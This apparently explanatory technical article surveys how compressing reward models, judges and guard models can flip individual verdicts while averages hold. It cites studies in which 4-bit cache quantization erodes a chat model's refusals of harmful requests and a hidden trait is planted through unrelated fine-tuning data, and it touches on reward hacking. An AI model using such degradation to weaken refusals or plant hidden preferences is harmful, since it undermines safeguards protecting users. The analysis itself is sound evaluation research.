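# Does compressing a reward model change which behaviours it rewards?

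## What are reward models and judges, and what does compression do to them?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and scores the response with a single number. Developers train it on choices between pairs of responses, so that the preferred response gets the higher score, and then use its scores to train other language models. An evaluator is any model that assesses text written by AI systems. Evaluators include reward models, judge models, which grade or compare responses in words, and guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe.

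Evaluators are large neural networks that take memory and time to run, so engineers often compress them. They store the model's numbers with fewer bits, remove parts of the network, or train a small model to imitate a large one. Compression can leave average accuracy nearly unchanged while switching some individual verdicts from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. This matters because another model learns from the individual verdicts. If the changed verdicts cluster in one kind of case, such as borderline requests for dangerous information, compression has altered which behaviours the evaluator rewards. Few researchers have compared a reward model with its own compressed copy case by case, so much of the evidence comes from compressed language models used for other tasks.

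### From a language model to a score

A language model ends in an output layer that assigns a number to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers copy a trained language model and replace that layer with a much smaller one that outputs a single number, the score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual design, in which the network processes the prompt and response together and the new layer computes the score from the network's internal state at the last token.

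The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a labeller has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. To get from two scores to a prediction about the labeller, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first one wins is

P(1 beats 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

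The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom. The chosen response warns against mixing bleach with ammonia, and the rejected one omits the warning. The reward model scores them 1.3 and 0.5, a difference, or score margin, of 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is 0.69, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 69 percent, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the margin would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. With a margin of 4, the loss is only 0.018. A pair's effect on the weights during training is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.69 for the wrongly ordered pair, 0.31 for the correctly ordered one and 0.018 for the one with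 a margin of 4. So a pair has little further effect on the weights once its margin is wide, and the loss doesn't guarantee that every pair will reach a wide margin.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss, as Lambert points out. A compressed reward model that shifted every score by the same amount would therefore rank responses as before. Compression can change the ranking only if it shifts the scores of two responses to the same prompt by different amounts.

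The standard way to test a reward model ignores the size of the margin between scores. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a verified better and worse response. A prompt counts as a win if the better response scores higher, so a margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 4. The safety section has 740 prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which contain alarming words but should be answered. Lambert and colleagues also note that accuracy on older preference test sets tops out at 60 to 70 percent because the people who labelled them disagreed. A reward model has little basis for a wide margin on pairs that people disagree about.

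### Verdicts, grades and labels

A judge model keeps the ordinary output layer and writes its assessment as text. It may need no special training. One widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, instructs a general language model to compare two answers, explain briefly, and finish with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. When developers train a judge to supply rewards, they usually call it a generative reward model.

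Judges produce different kinds of output in different training pipelines. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on training the language model CompassMax-V3, describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that outputs A, B or TIE. When a reference answer exists, a response earns a reward of 1 if the judge rates it better than or equal to the reference, and 0 if worse. The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) instead outputs a confidence that the response beats a fixed reference. The same pipeline uses a second judge for long research reports, which it marks against a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

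These choices affect how much a small disturbance changes the reward. If a scalar score shifts by 0.05, the reward is off by 0.05. In the CompassMax scheme, a disturbance that turns a tie into a loss changes the reward from 1 to 0, while a smaller one leaves it unchanged.

Guard models have the narrowest output. Meta's Llama Guard models write "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the hazard categories that the text violates. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a compressed guard model for mobile phones that needs only 20 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary for its output.

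A flip is a case where the compressed evaluator gives a different verdict from its uncompressed original, the reference evaluator. The margin changes sign in a scalar reward model, the letter or grade changes in a judge, and the label changes in a guard.

### What evaluators are for

Evaluators do four jobs. The best known is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model under training (the policy) writes responses, the evaluator scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Algorithms use the score in different ways. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the optimizer weights each response by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical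 Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, observe that the worst response in an excellent group still receives a penalty, so small differences in score can matter even when all the scores are high.

In best-of-N selection, the system samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, either to show to a user or to collect as training data, so only the top of the ranking matters. Evaluators also grade benchmarks and safety tests, where developers mostly look at totals, and a verdict that flips one way can cancel one that flips the other way. Finally, evaluators filter live traffic. A guard checks each message on its way in or out and blocks what it labels unsafe. Flips don't cancel here, because a harmful request that gets through is still a failure even if the guard has also stopped blocking many harmless ones.

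### Why anyone compresses an evaluator

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the classic algorithm for training on human preferences, uses four models: the policy; a critic, which estimates how much reward a response will earn; a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting policy that keeps the trained one from drifting too far; and the reward model. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *HybridFlow* that the reward and reference models only run forward passes, so they need little memory beyond what their weights take up. The policy and critic need far more memory because they are also being trained.

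How much more follows from an accounting convention that *ZeRO* (2019) introduced and that Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, sets out item by item. For each parameter, a model in training needs 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer maintains. That makes 16 bytes, against 2 for a frozen model. For four models of 7 billion parameters each, leaving aside the intermediate results of the computation, the sum is:

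| Model | State | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | in training | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | in training | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | | 252 GB |

At 4 bits per weight, the reward model would shrink from 14 GB to about 3.5 GB. That would save 10.5 GB, or 4 percent of the total, which hardly seems worth any risk of changing the reward.

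The proportions differ in practice, however, because training systems often split the optimizer's data and the master weights across GPUs while every GPU keeps a full copy of the rest. With eight GPUs, the same arithmetic gives 105 GB on each, of which the reward model takes 13 percent. This is close to the 112 GB of model memory that Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, estimated for such a set-up with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They extrapolated from a smaller model because the full version did not fit on their machines. They then measured a variant that uses less memory, LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and freezes everything else. Model memory fell to 53.2 GB, roughly four bare copies of the weights, so a 4-bit reward model would save about a fifth of it.

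Evaluators can also be much larger than the policy. Sheng and colleagues mention 7-billion-parameter policies that train with 70-billion-parameter reward models, and storing such a reward model in 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 frees 105 GB. Generative reward models need further computation because they write out their reasoning. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have turned scoring from a light computation into a full language-model workload that competes with the policy for GPUs. The paper lists DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and Kimi-K3 among the models whose developers have adopted such judges, and one of its test configurations pairs a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 30-billion-parameter judge. Memory traffic limits the speed of text generation, so compressing a judge's weights can also speed up its scoring.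 The evaluator stays frozen throughout training, so engineers can compress it just once.

Outside training, developers compress these models to fit them on a device or to handle a large volume of traffic. Fedorov and colleagues shrank their guard model from 2.8 GB to about 0.4 GB so that it could run on a phone. The developer Atla offers 8-bit and 4-bit versions of its Selene judge models alongside the originals on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

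### Quantization

The compression described so far reduces the size of the stored model. Researchers also use the word "compression" for the way a reward model condenses a text into an internal representation. Information-bottleneck training deliberately limits how much of the text that representation retains, to try to discard features unrelated to preference. This training does not reduce the number of weights or the bits used for each, and the behaviour of models trained this way is a separate subject.

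Quantization replaces each number in a model with a nearby value from a short list. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, so a 4-bit integer format (INT4) allows the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Real weights are mostly small fractions, and a scale factor has to translate between the two. Fedorov and colleagues divide the weights that feed each neuron into groups of 256 and give each group its own scale s:

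s = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 7.5

quantized weight = s × clip(round(weight / s), −8, 7)

Here "round" goes to the nearest whole number and "clip" pulls anything outside the range back to its edge. Take a group of six weights whose largest is 0.75, which makes s equal to 0.1:

| Weight | Weight / s | Stored integer | Value after quantization | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
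| −0.42 | −4.2 | −4 | −0.40 | +0.02 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.30 | +0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| −0.18 | −1.8 | −2 | −0.20 | −0.02 |

The first weight rounds up to 8, and clipping lowers it to 7. The weights 0.31 and 0.26 are now equal, and 0.04 has become 0. No error exceeds half of s. If all six inputs to the neuron equal 1, its sum drops from 0.76 to 0.70.

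The largest weight in a group sets the step size, s, for all the others. Adding a weight of 3.0 to this group would raise s to 0.4, so −0.18 would round to zero too. In smaller groups, a large weight affects fewer others, but more scales are needed. If each scale takes 16 bits, a group of 256 adds 0.06 bits per weight and a group of 32 adds 0.5.

Engineers can also quantize the activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers as the model runs. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses WxAy to mean x-bit weights and y-bit activations, so W4A16 leaves the activations at 16 bits and W8A8 puts both at 8. The guard for phones uses W4A8. Floating-point formats, whose allowed values lie closer together near zero, have also become common. *QUADS* (2026) calls the 8-bit format FP8 the default for high-throughput serving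 and describes a newer 4-bit format, NVFP4, which has a scale for each block of values.

Rounding can happen after training or during it. Post-training quantization rounds the finished weights. Some methods first run sample texts, known as calibration data, through the model to decide how best to round. In quantization-aware training, the model computes its outputs with rounded weights while the optimizer updates an unrounded copy. Over many steps, the weights settle at values where rounding does less harm. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its true gradient is zero there and can't guide the weight updates. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding step when passing gradients backwards.

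Quantizing a model during training is not always the better choice, even when there is time for it. Fedorov and colleagues trained most of their guard model's layers with quantization in the loop, but found plain rounding good enough for the table that turns tokens into vectors. *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that reasoning models performed better when quantization followed reinforcement learning than when it began abruptly partway through. Those models solve problems, so the result may not carry over to models that score answers.

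### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers, and the hard part is choosing which ones. For their guard model, Fedorov and colleagues measured how much each layer changes the direction of the vector that passes through it, and cut 4 of the 16 layers on that basis. They then ranked the neurons inside the layers by average squared activation over the training data, and used the ranking to reduce the width from 8,192 to 6,400 neurons.

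Averages of this kind favour neurons that are often active. A neuron that outputs 0.5 on every text has a mean square of 0.25. One that outputs 10 on a single text in a thousand, and zero otherwise, has a mean square of 0.1 and would be pruned first, even if that one text is the kind of request the guard is meant to catch. This example is calculated from the criterion and has not been tested on an evaluator, and the fine-tuning that normally follows pruning may restore some of what was lost.

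Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than labels alone. A 70 percent probability of "unsafe", for example, also shows that the case is borderline. Fedorov and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard as the teacher. Their student scored 1.3 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

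A distilled student may share no weights with its teacher, and it has imitated the teacher only on the texts in its training set, so its errors on other texts can take almost any form. A model changed only by post-training quantization keeps every layer of the original, and each weight differs from its original value by a small, known amount, so a rounding error can be traced from the weights to the score.

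## Why would rounding a model's weights reverse some preferences and leave others alone?

Rounding a reward model's weights changes the scores of both responses in a pair. The preference reverses only if the lower-scoring response gains on the other by more than the original gap between their scores, so close preferences are at risk while clear ones mostly survive. Reversals do the most harm when they tend to favour one kind of response, which can happen within a narrow group of cases even when the rounding errors look random. This account is based on measurements of language models, classifiers and search models, so applying it to reward models is an inference.

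### From a rounding error to a reversed preference

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the score as a product of two vectors, r = w · h. Here h is the network's internal state at the last token and w holds the weights of the output layer. For two responses to the same prompt, the score margin is

m = r₁ − r₂ = w · (h₁ − h₂).

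Compression changes h, because the earlier layers now compute with rounded weights. It also changes w if engineers round the output layer. Call the resulting errors in the two scores e₁ and e₂. The compressed model's margin is then

(r₁ + e₁) − (r₂ + e₂) = m + d, where d = e₁ − e₂.

If the reference evaluator prefers the first response, m is positive, and the preference flips exactly when d is below −m. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) derives the same condition for a language model's choice of the next token.

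Any error that the two scores share cancels out in d, the difference between e₁ and e₂. Both responses follow the same prompt and may share much of their wording, so e₁ and e₂ are probably somewhat positively correlated. If each has a standard deviation of 0.3 and their correlation is 0.5, d also has a standard deviation of 0.3. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of d is only 0.13, and fewer preferences flip.

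Turning the condition into a probability requires a distribution for d. Since d adds up a great many small contributions, a normal distribution is a natural first guess. With mean μ and standard deviation σ,

P(flip) = P(d < −m) = Φ(−(m + μ) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The randomness here is across pairs. Numerical noise aside, a compressed model makes the same error each time it scores the same pair. With σ = 0.3, the formula gives:

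| Margin m | Chance of a flip, μ = 0 | Chance of a flip, μ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 2 | almost never | almost never |

The curve fits at least one kind of model well. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding*, 2026) quantized the weights and activations of two diffusion language models, which fill in the blanks of a text in parallel, to 4 bits and recorded about 200,000 token choices. A normal curve with μ = 0 and a fitted σ differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for the other. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, 47 percent flipped in one model and 51 percent in the other.

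Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, measured both μ and σ on a model that works more like an evaluator. It reads a text and a question and gives each of several named options a probability. They fitted a straight line to the margins before and after rounding, in units of log-probability. The slope stayed between 0.95 and 1.01. The intercept corresponds to μ, and the scatter around the line corresponds to σ. The fourth column below shows the results of applying the formula to their fits.

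| Bits per weight | Intercept | Scatter | Calculated flip chance at a margin of 1 | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.02 | 0.14 | almost 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 11% | 2.9% |
| 4 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 33% | 5.4% |
| 3 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 54% | 15.3% |

The negative intercepts at low precision are probably partly due to the task. The margin after rounding is measured against whichever rival option then scores highest, and noise is likely to raise the score of at least one of several rivals. The margin therefore shrinks on average, even if the noise favours no particular option. *HiFA4* (2026) reports a similar narrowing with 4-bit attention, on questions that the model still answered correctly. The shrinkage caused by having several rivals should disappear when only two responses are compared, but it should appear in best-of-N selection,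 where the top response has many rivals.

The formula works less well for pruning. When Khan and Tiwari removed the top 8 of their model's 28 layers, margins shrank to about a ninth of their size, yet only 2.4 percent of decisions flipped, compared with the 11.6 percent predicted by the fitted line. Shrinking every margin by the same factor doesn't reverse any preferences, and a single σ for all pairs poorly describes the effect of deleting layers.

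Even for rounding, the errors need not be normal or independent. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) offers a bound that assumes neither. A flip requires an error at least as large as the margin, so for any threshold τ,

P(flip) ≤ P(|m| ≤ τ) + P(|d| ≥ τ).

Suppose the scores of the two responses differ by 0.5 or less in 6 percent of test pairs, and rounding changes that difference by 0.5 or more in 1 percent of pairs. Then at most 7 percent of preferences can flip. Engineers can estimate the 6 percent figure before they compress anything, because it depends only on the uncompressed model and the test pairs.

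### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose that μ is 0 and that a reward model scores 100 pairs, each with a margin of 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that margin means a 55 percent chance that the labeller agrees. If those probabilities are accurate, the reference evaluator is right on 55 pairs and wrong on 45. If σ is 0.3, a quarter of each group flips, so about 14 verdicts go from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. Accuracy drops by less than 3 points even though 25 verdicts change.

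Khan and Tiwari saw this pattern on 800 questions from public benchmarks, which were unlike their model's training data. Rounding to 4 bits changed 171 answers, of which 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another. That is 21.4 percent of answers, compared with only 4.3 percent on familiar material. Close calls explain much of this difference, since 59 percent of the unfamiliar questions had a margin below 1, against 4 percent of the familiar ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had already linked low margins to changed answers in compressed language models. A slice with many flips may therefore just contain many close calls, and its flips may not favour any particular behaviour.

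A shift does a different kind of damage because it flips more preferences in one direction than the other. Take 100 borderline requests, each with a cautious and a less cautious response, and now let m be the cautious response's score minus the other's. Suppose m is 0.2 on half the pairs and −0.2 on the other half, so the reference evaluator prefers caution on 50 pairs. With μ at 0, about 13 preferences flip in each direction and the total stays at 50. With μ at −0.3, about 32 of the 50 preferences for caution flip, against about 2 of the 50 for the less cautious response. The compressed model then prefers caution on about 21 of the 100 pairs, so it now favours less cautious responses to requests of this kind.

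Averaging over more data does not remove the shift. The mean of 1,000 independent errors with μ = 0 and σ = 0.3 is typically about 0.01 in size. If μ is −0.3, the mean stays near −0.3, and training on those pairs consistently pushes the policy in the same direction.

Overall accuracy can hide such a change. Suppose the affected pairs make up 2 percent of a 5,000-pair test set, and accuracy on them falls by 15 points. That adds 15 errors and lowers overall accuracy by 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 points. A gain of 0.31 points on the other 98 percent would offset the drop.

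### How unbiased rounding can produce a shift

Rounding to the nearest allowed value doesn't inherently favour any behaviour, and its effects look balanced across ordinary text. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined close calls in 372 combinations of language model, text collection and compression setting. In the median combination, compression narrowed the margin in 50.4 percent of close calls and widened it in the rest. This supports μ = 0 as an average over all close calls, but opposite shifts in two small groups of close calls would leave that average unchanged.

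Such shifts can arise because engineers round a model's weights once, so the same errors affect every text that relies on those weights. In the worked example of quantization above, the six rounding errors averaged only −0.01, but a text that activates only the input whose weight rose from 0.26 to 0.30 always gets a result that is too high. An input whose weight fell from 0.04 to 0 no longer affects the result. If a feature such as a safety warning affects the score mainly through a few weights, errors in those weights raise or lower the reward for that feature wherever it appears.

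Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found that two 4-bit rounding methods shifted a chat model's preference in opposite directions. They instructed one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love pandas and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned fresh copies on those lists, which contained no references to pandas. When asked for their favourite animal, these copies gave "panda" a probability of 53 to 56 percent, against 17 percent for control models trained on neutral number lists. Half-Quadratic Quantization (HQQ) raised the probability to between 61 and 67 percent, while NormalFloat (NF4) lowered it to between 28 and 30 percent. The controls stayed near 17 percent, and the overall size of the rounding errors differed by only about 4 percent between the methods.

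Masud and Shefa separated the size of the errors from their arrangement by shuffling HQQ's errors within each group of 64 weights. One shuffle lowered the panda probability to about 25 percent, and another raised it to between 70 and 77 percent. The controls changed by less than 2 points under both of these shuffles, although two other shuffles lowered them by about 7 points. Two models from separate training runs moved in the same direction in the most extreme cases. In the formula's terms, errors of a fixed size produced very different values of μ on one kind of question.

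It is uncertain how far this applies to reward models. The experiment covered only one model and one harmless trait. The preference was much more stable when Masud and Shefa taught it openly, through text about pandas. Under the same treatments, its advantage over the controls ranged from 0.64 to 1.19 times the original value, compared with 0.22 to 1.58 times for the hidden preference. Reward models learn from explicit choices, which is closer to the open case. However, open training also required smaller weight changes, and we can't tell from this experiment whether those changes or the training method made the preference more stable.

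### What could single out rare cases

One possible cause is the calibration data. Methods such as GPTQ choose the rounded weights Ŵ to keep a layer's outputs close to the originals, roughly by minimising

‖WX − ŴX‖²,

where X contains the layer's inputs on the calibration texts. If an input is zero on all of those texts, an error in its weight adds nothing to this sum, however much it matters on a text from outside the sample. Calibration on encyclopedia articles could thus leave large errors in weights that matter mainly for, say, requests about poisons.

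Felicio's results suggest how large this effect is. Four methods calibrated on Wikipedia text had disturbed the models' output probabilities on programming tasks. Recalibrating them on Python files cut the disturbance, measured as KL divergence, by a median of 28 percent. Felicio also found that flips grow roughly with the square root of this divergence, so recalibrating would cut flips by about 15 percent. Choosing better calibration texts is therefore one possible remedy, but most of the disturbance remained. Calibration texts also can't explain the panda results, because neither HQQ nor NF4 uses any.

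Pruning could cause a shift more confined to one kind of request. Fedorov and colleagues ranked neurons by their average squared activation, a criterion that can discard a neuron with a strong but very rare response. If such a neuron adds 0.5 to the score of a refusal on one rare kind of request and nothing otherwise, removing it lowers the refusal's margin by 0.5 on every pair of that kind and leaves all other pairs unchanged. Every preference for refusal by less than 0.5 on those pairs reverses, but overall accuracy barely changes because the requests are rare. Experiments would have to show whether evaluators contain such neurons.

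A more general hypothesis is that rare cases depend on few components, so errors average out less. If 100 components contribute equally to a signal and each has an independent error of 10 percent, the total is off by about 1 percent. With 4 components, it is off by about 5 percent. Liu (2025) argues in the position paper *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* that reward models develop separate circuits (groups of neurons that together perform one function) for rare preference scenarios. Liu counts a circuit as specialised if its average activation is higher on rare inputs than on common ones by some threshold, and argues that such circuits make unreliable predictions because they get little training.

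Liu reports no experiments and discusses reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward. Applying Liu's account to compression is a further step, and parts of the account don't fit compression well. Liu builds on work in which language models handle rare words through subnetworks spread across the whole model, and such subnetworks might contain enough neurons for rounding errors to average out. Researchers could still test the hypothesis by finding the neurons that respond more strongly to rare cases, compressing only those, and measuring the change in score.

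The best experimental support for damage to a few components comes from refusals in chat models. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) quantized the key-value cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, and left the weights unchanged. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2 percent of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3 percent. They argue that refusal depends on a small number of internal directions, while perplexity reflects the whole representation. Weak signals are damaged most when they share a scale with strong ones, just as one large weight can cause smaller weights near it to be rounded to zero. Giving each channel of the cache its own scale at Mistral-7B's most sensitive layer prevented 77 percent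 of the lost refusals there.

A preference can also shift without damage to the components that hold it. In Masud and Shefa's models, both 4-bit methods preserved more than 99 percent of the weight change from fine-tuning, measured along its original direction, yet the two methods moved the behaviour in opposite directions. Rounding only the output layer to 3 bits lowered the panda probability to about 42 percent, although fine-tuning had not changed that layer. The output layer's counterpart in a reward model is the vector w, through which every preference affects the score.

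### Tied scores

Low precision can also erase a preference without reversing it. BF16, a common 16-bit format for running language models, uses only seven bits for the mantissa, which holds a number's significant digits. The gaps between neighbouring BF16 values widen as numbers grow, from 0.004 between 0.5 and 1 to 0.03 between 4 and 8, and 0.06 between 8 and 16. Scores of 5.00 and 5.01 therefore both become 5, and the preference between them disappears. Adding 10 to every reward changes no preference in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 it would move scores between 0.5 and 1 into a range where the gaps are sixteen times as wide.

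*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of low precision on rerankers, which score how relevant a document is to a search query. Like a reward model, a reranker reads two texts together and outputs a score. For one query, five documents with scores from 0.99914 to 0.99948 all came out as exactly 1 in BF16. Such ties were the biggest problem for a model that converts its raw outputs into probabilities, because these cluster near 1. Over 717 queries, its result on a standard ranking measure could vary by 38 points out of 100, depending only on how the software ordered tied documents.

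The ties also distorted comparisons between models. In BF16 this reranker appeared to beat a rival by 75.0 to 74.5 on another ranking measure, but it lost by 68.4 to 74.2 when the scores were averaged over all possible orderings of the ties. Yang and colleagues suspect this happened because relevant documents tended to come earlier in the files and the software kept tied documents in file order. A preference test that lists the chosen response first and breaks ties the same way would overstate a reward model's accuracy.

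They cut the 38-point range to 1.2 points by converting the raw outputs to 32 bits before computing the probabilities. The same step should help a judge model that outputs its confidence as a probability, but it can't help a reward model whose raw score is already in BF16, because the extra digits have already been lost. Such a model needs the output layer itself to run in 32 bits, as Felicio did when measuring margins. Without that change, the two highest-scoring tokens tied exactly at a median of 1.2 percent of steps in the uncompressed language models, and these ties accounted for most of the flips under the mildest compression.

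## What do compressed language models show about change hidden behind averages?

When researchers compare compressed models with their originals case by case, they usually find far more changed answers than the averages suggest. Most of the changes occur where the original model had low confidence, and many cancel out in the average. But in some groups of cases, most of the changes are in the same direction. Nearly all of this work studies models that label pictures, answer questions or write text, so it is indirect evidence about reward models.

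### What pruned image classifiers forget

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared sets of 30 image classifiers, each set trained at a different level of pruning, with 30 unpruned ones. The main test was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7 to 75.9 percent, but accuracy in 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90 percent of the weights lowered average accuracy to 72.6 percent and raised the number of classes that differed significantly from the average change to 637. The classes that did worse than average lost far more than the others gained.

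At the 5 percent significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the test by chance, so the smaller counts overstate the effect of compression. Storing weights in 16 bits, which hardly alters a model, produced 58 such classes, and two kinds of 8-bit quantization produced 119 and 144. This suggests that 8-bit quantization had a real but modest effect on particular classes, while heavy pruning had a large one.

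The same caution applies to single images. At 90 percent pruning, the most common label among the 30 models changed for 5,136 of 50,000 test images, but it also changed for 2,019 in the 16-bit set, probably because those models came from separate training runs.

The images affected by heavy pruning were already hard for unpruned models, which got only 40 percent of them right, against 77 percent overall. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images. Among the affected images, 44 percent required a fine distinction, such as one kind of crab from another, compared with 9 percent of the rest. A fifth of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, about twice the usual share. For a reward model, the nearest equivalent is probably preference pairs that labellers disagree about.

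*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) then measured how compression affects errors for different groups, using classifiers trained to identify whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training images and blond women 14 percent. Pruning 95 percent of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7 to 93.4 percent, but raised the false positive rate by 49.5 percent for men and 6.3 percent for women, in relative terms.

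In absolute terms, the men's rate rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent and the women's from 4.1 to 4.4 percent. By contrast, the rate of missed blonds rose more for women, from 19 to 27 percent, than for men, from 63 to 68 percent. Total errors grew by about a quarter for both sexes, but among men they rose by 49 percent for older men and 8 percent for younger ones. Which group is most affected can therefore depend on the type of error, so an evaluation of a guard model would need to count false alarms and missed harms separately.

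### Answers that change while accuracy holds

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with chat models. They counted a flip when an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and they counted changes from one wrong answer to another separately. One test was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on many subjects. The uncompressed Llama2-7b chat model answered 47.2 percent of them correctly.

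| Compression of Llama2-7b chat | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips | All changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, W8A16 | +0.08 | 0.60% | 0.84% |
| bitsandbytes, W8A8 | −0.30 | 4.15% | 6.44% |
| AWQ, W4A16 | −0.62 | 7.50% | 11.93% |
| GPTQ, W4A16 | −0.58 | 8.26% | 12.53% |
| bitsandbytes, W4A4 | −1.51 | 10.65% | 16.63% |
| SmoothQuant, W8A8 | −2.36 | 13.62% | 20.93% |

With 4-bit GPTQ, accuracy fell by a net 0.58 points and 8.26 percent of answers flipped between right and wrong, which implies that 4.4 percent went from right to wrong and 3.8 percent from wrong to right. Another 4.3 percent changed from one wrong answer to another. The number of bits poorly predicts the damage, which differs by a factor of more than twenty between two of the 8-bit methods. SmoothQuant rounds both the weights and the activations, while GPTQ leaves the activations at 16 bits.

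The numbers of right answers lost and gained nearly balance, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer has only one right option to change to. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers being less stable. The gap in probability between the model's first and second choices averaged 0.72 when it was right and 0.49 when it was wrong. GPTQ at 4 bits changed 9.3 percent of the right answers and 15.3 percent of the wrong ones.

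Newly right and newly wrong verdicts can cancel out even more closely in an evaluator that compares two responses, because every wrong verdict that flips becomes right. Suppose a reward model agrees with the labellers on 75 percent of pairs, and compression flips 4 percent of its right verdicts and 12 percent of its wrong ones. Then 3 percent of all verdicts change from right to wrong and 3 percent from wrong to right, so accuracy stays at 75 percent although 6 percent of the verdicts have changed.

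Whether such changes matter depends on the use. Dutta and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade replies in 80 two-turn conversations. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama2-70b's average grade fell from 7.43 to 6.80 out of 10, although its accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.45 points. The grades are noisy, however, and some compressed versions of the 13-billion-parameter model outscored the original. Dutta and colleagues treat flips as a warning sign that may or may not be followed by visible harm.

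Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose a measure called Correctness Agreement (CA), which is the share of cases that both the original and the compressed model get right. If their accuracies are A₀ and A₁, then

max(0, A₀ + A₁ − 1) ≤ CA ≤ min(A₀, A₁).

The upper limit holds because the two models can't both be right more often than either one is. The lower limit is how often both are right when their errors overlap as little as possible. Two models that are each 60 percent accurate may therefore both be right in anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of cases.

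For Llama2-7b chat with 4-bit GPTQ, the flip figures give a CA, the share of all cases that both models get right, of 42.8 percent. Dividing by the original model's accuracy shows that the compressed model kept 91 percent of the original's right answers. CA is hard to interpret without that division, because a model with 60 percent accuracy gets a CA of only 60 percent against an identical copy of itself. CA also leaves out changes on cases that the original got wrong. A policy learns from the verdicts on those cases too, so counting all disagreements with the reference evaluator is more informative, and it needs no correct labels.

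### Fifty quantized models tested for social bias

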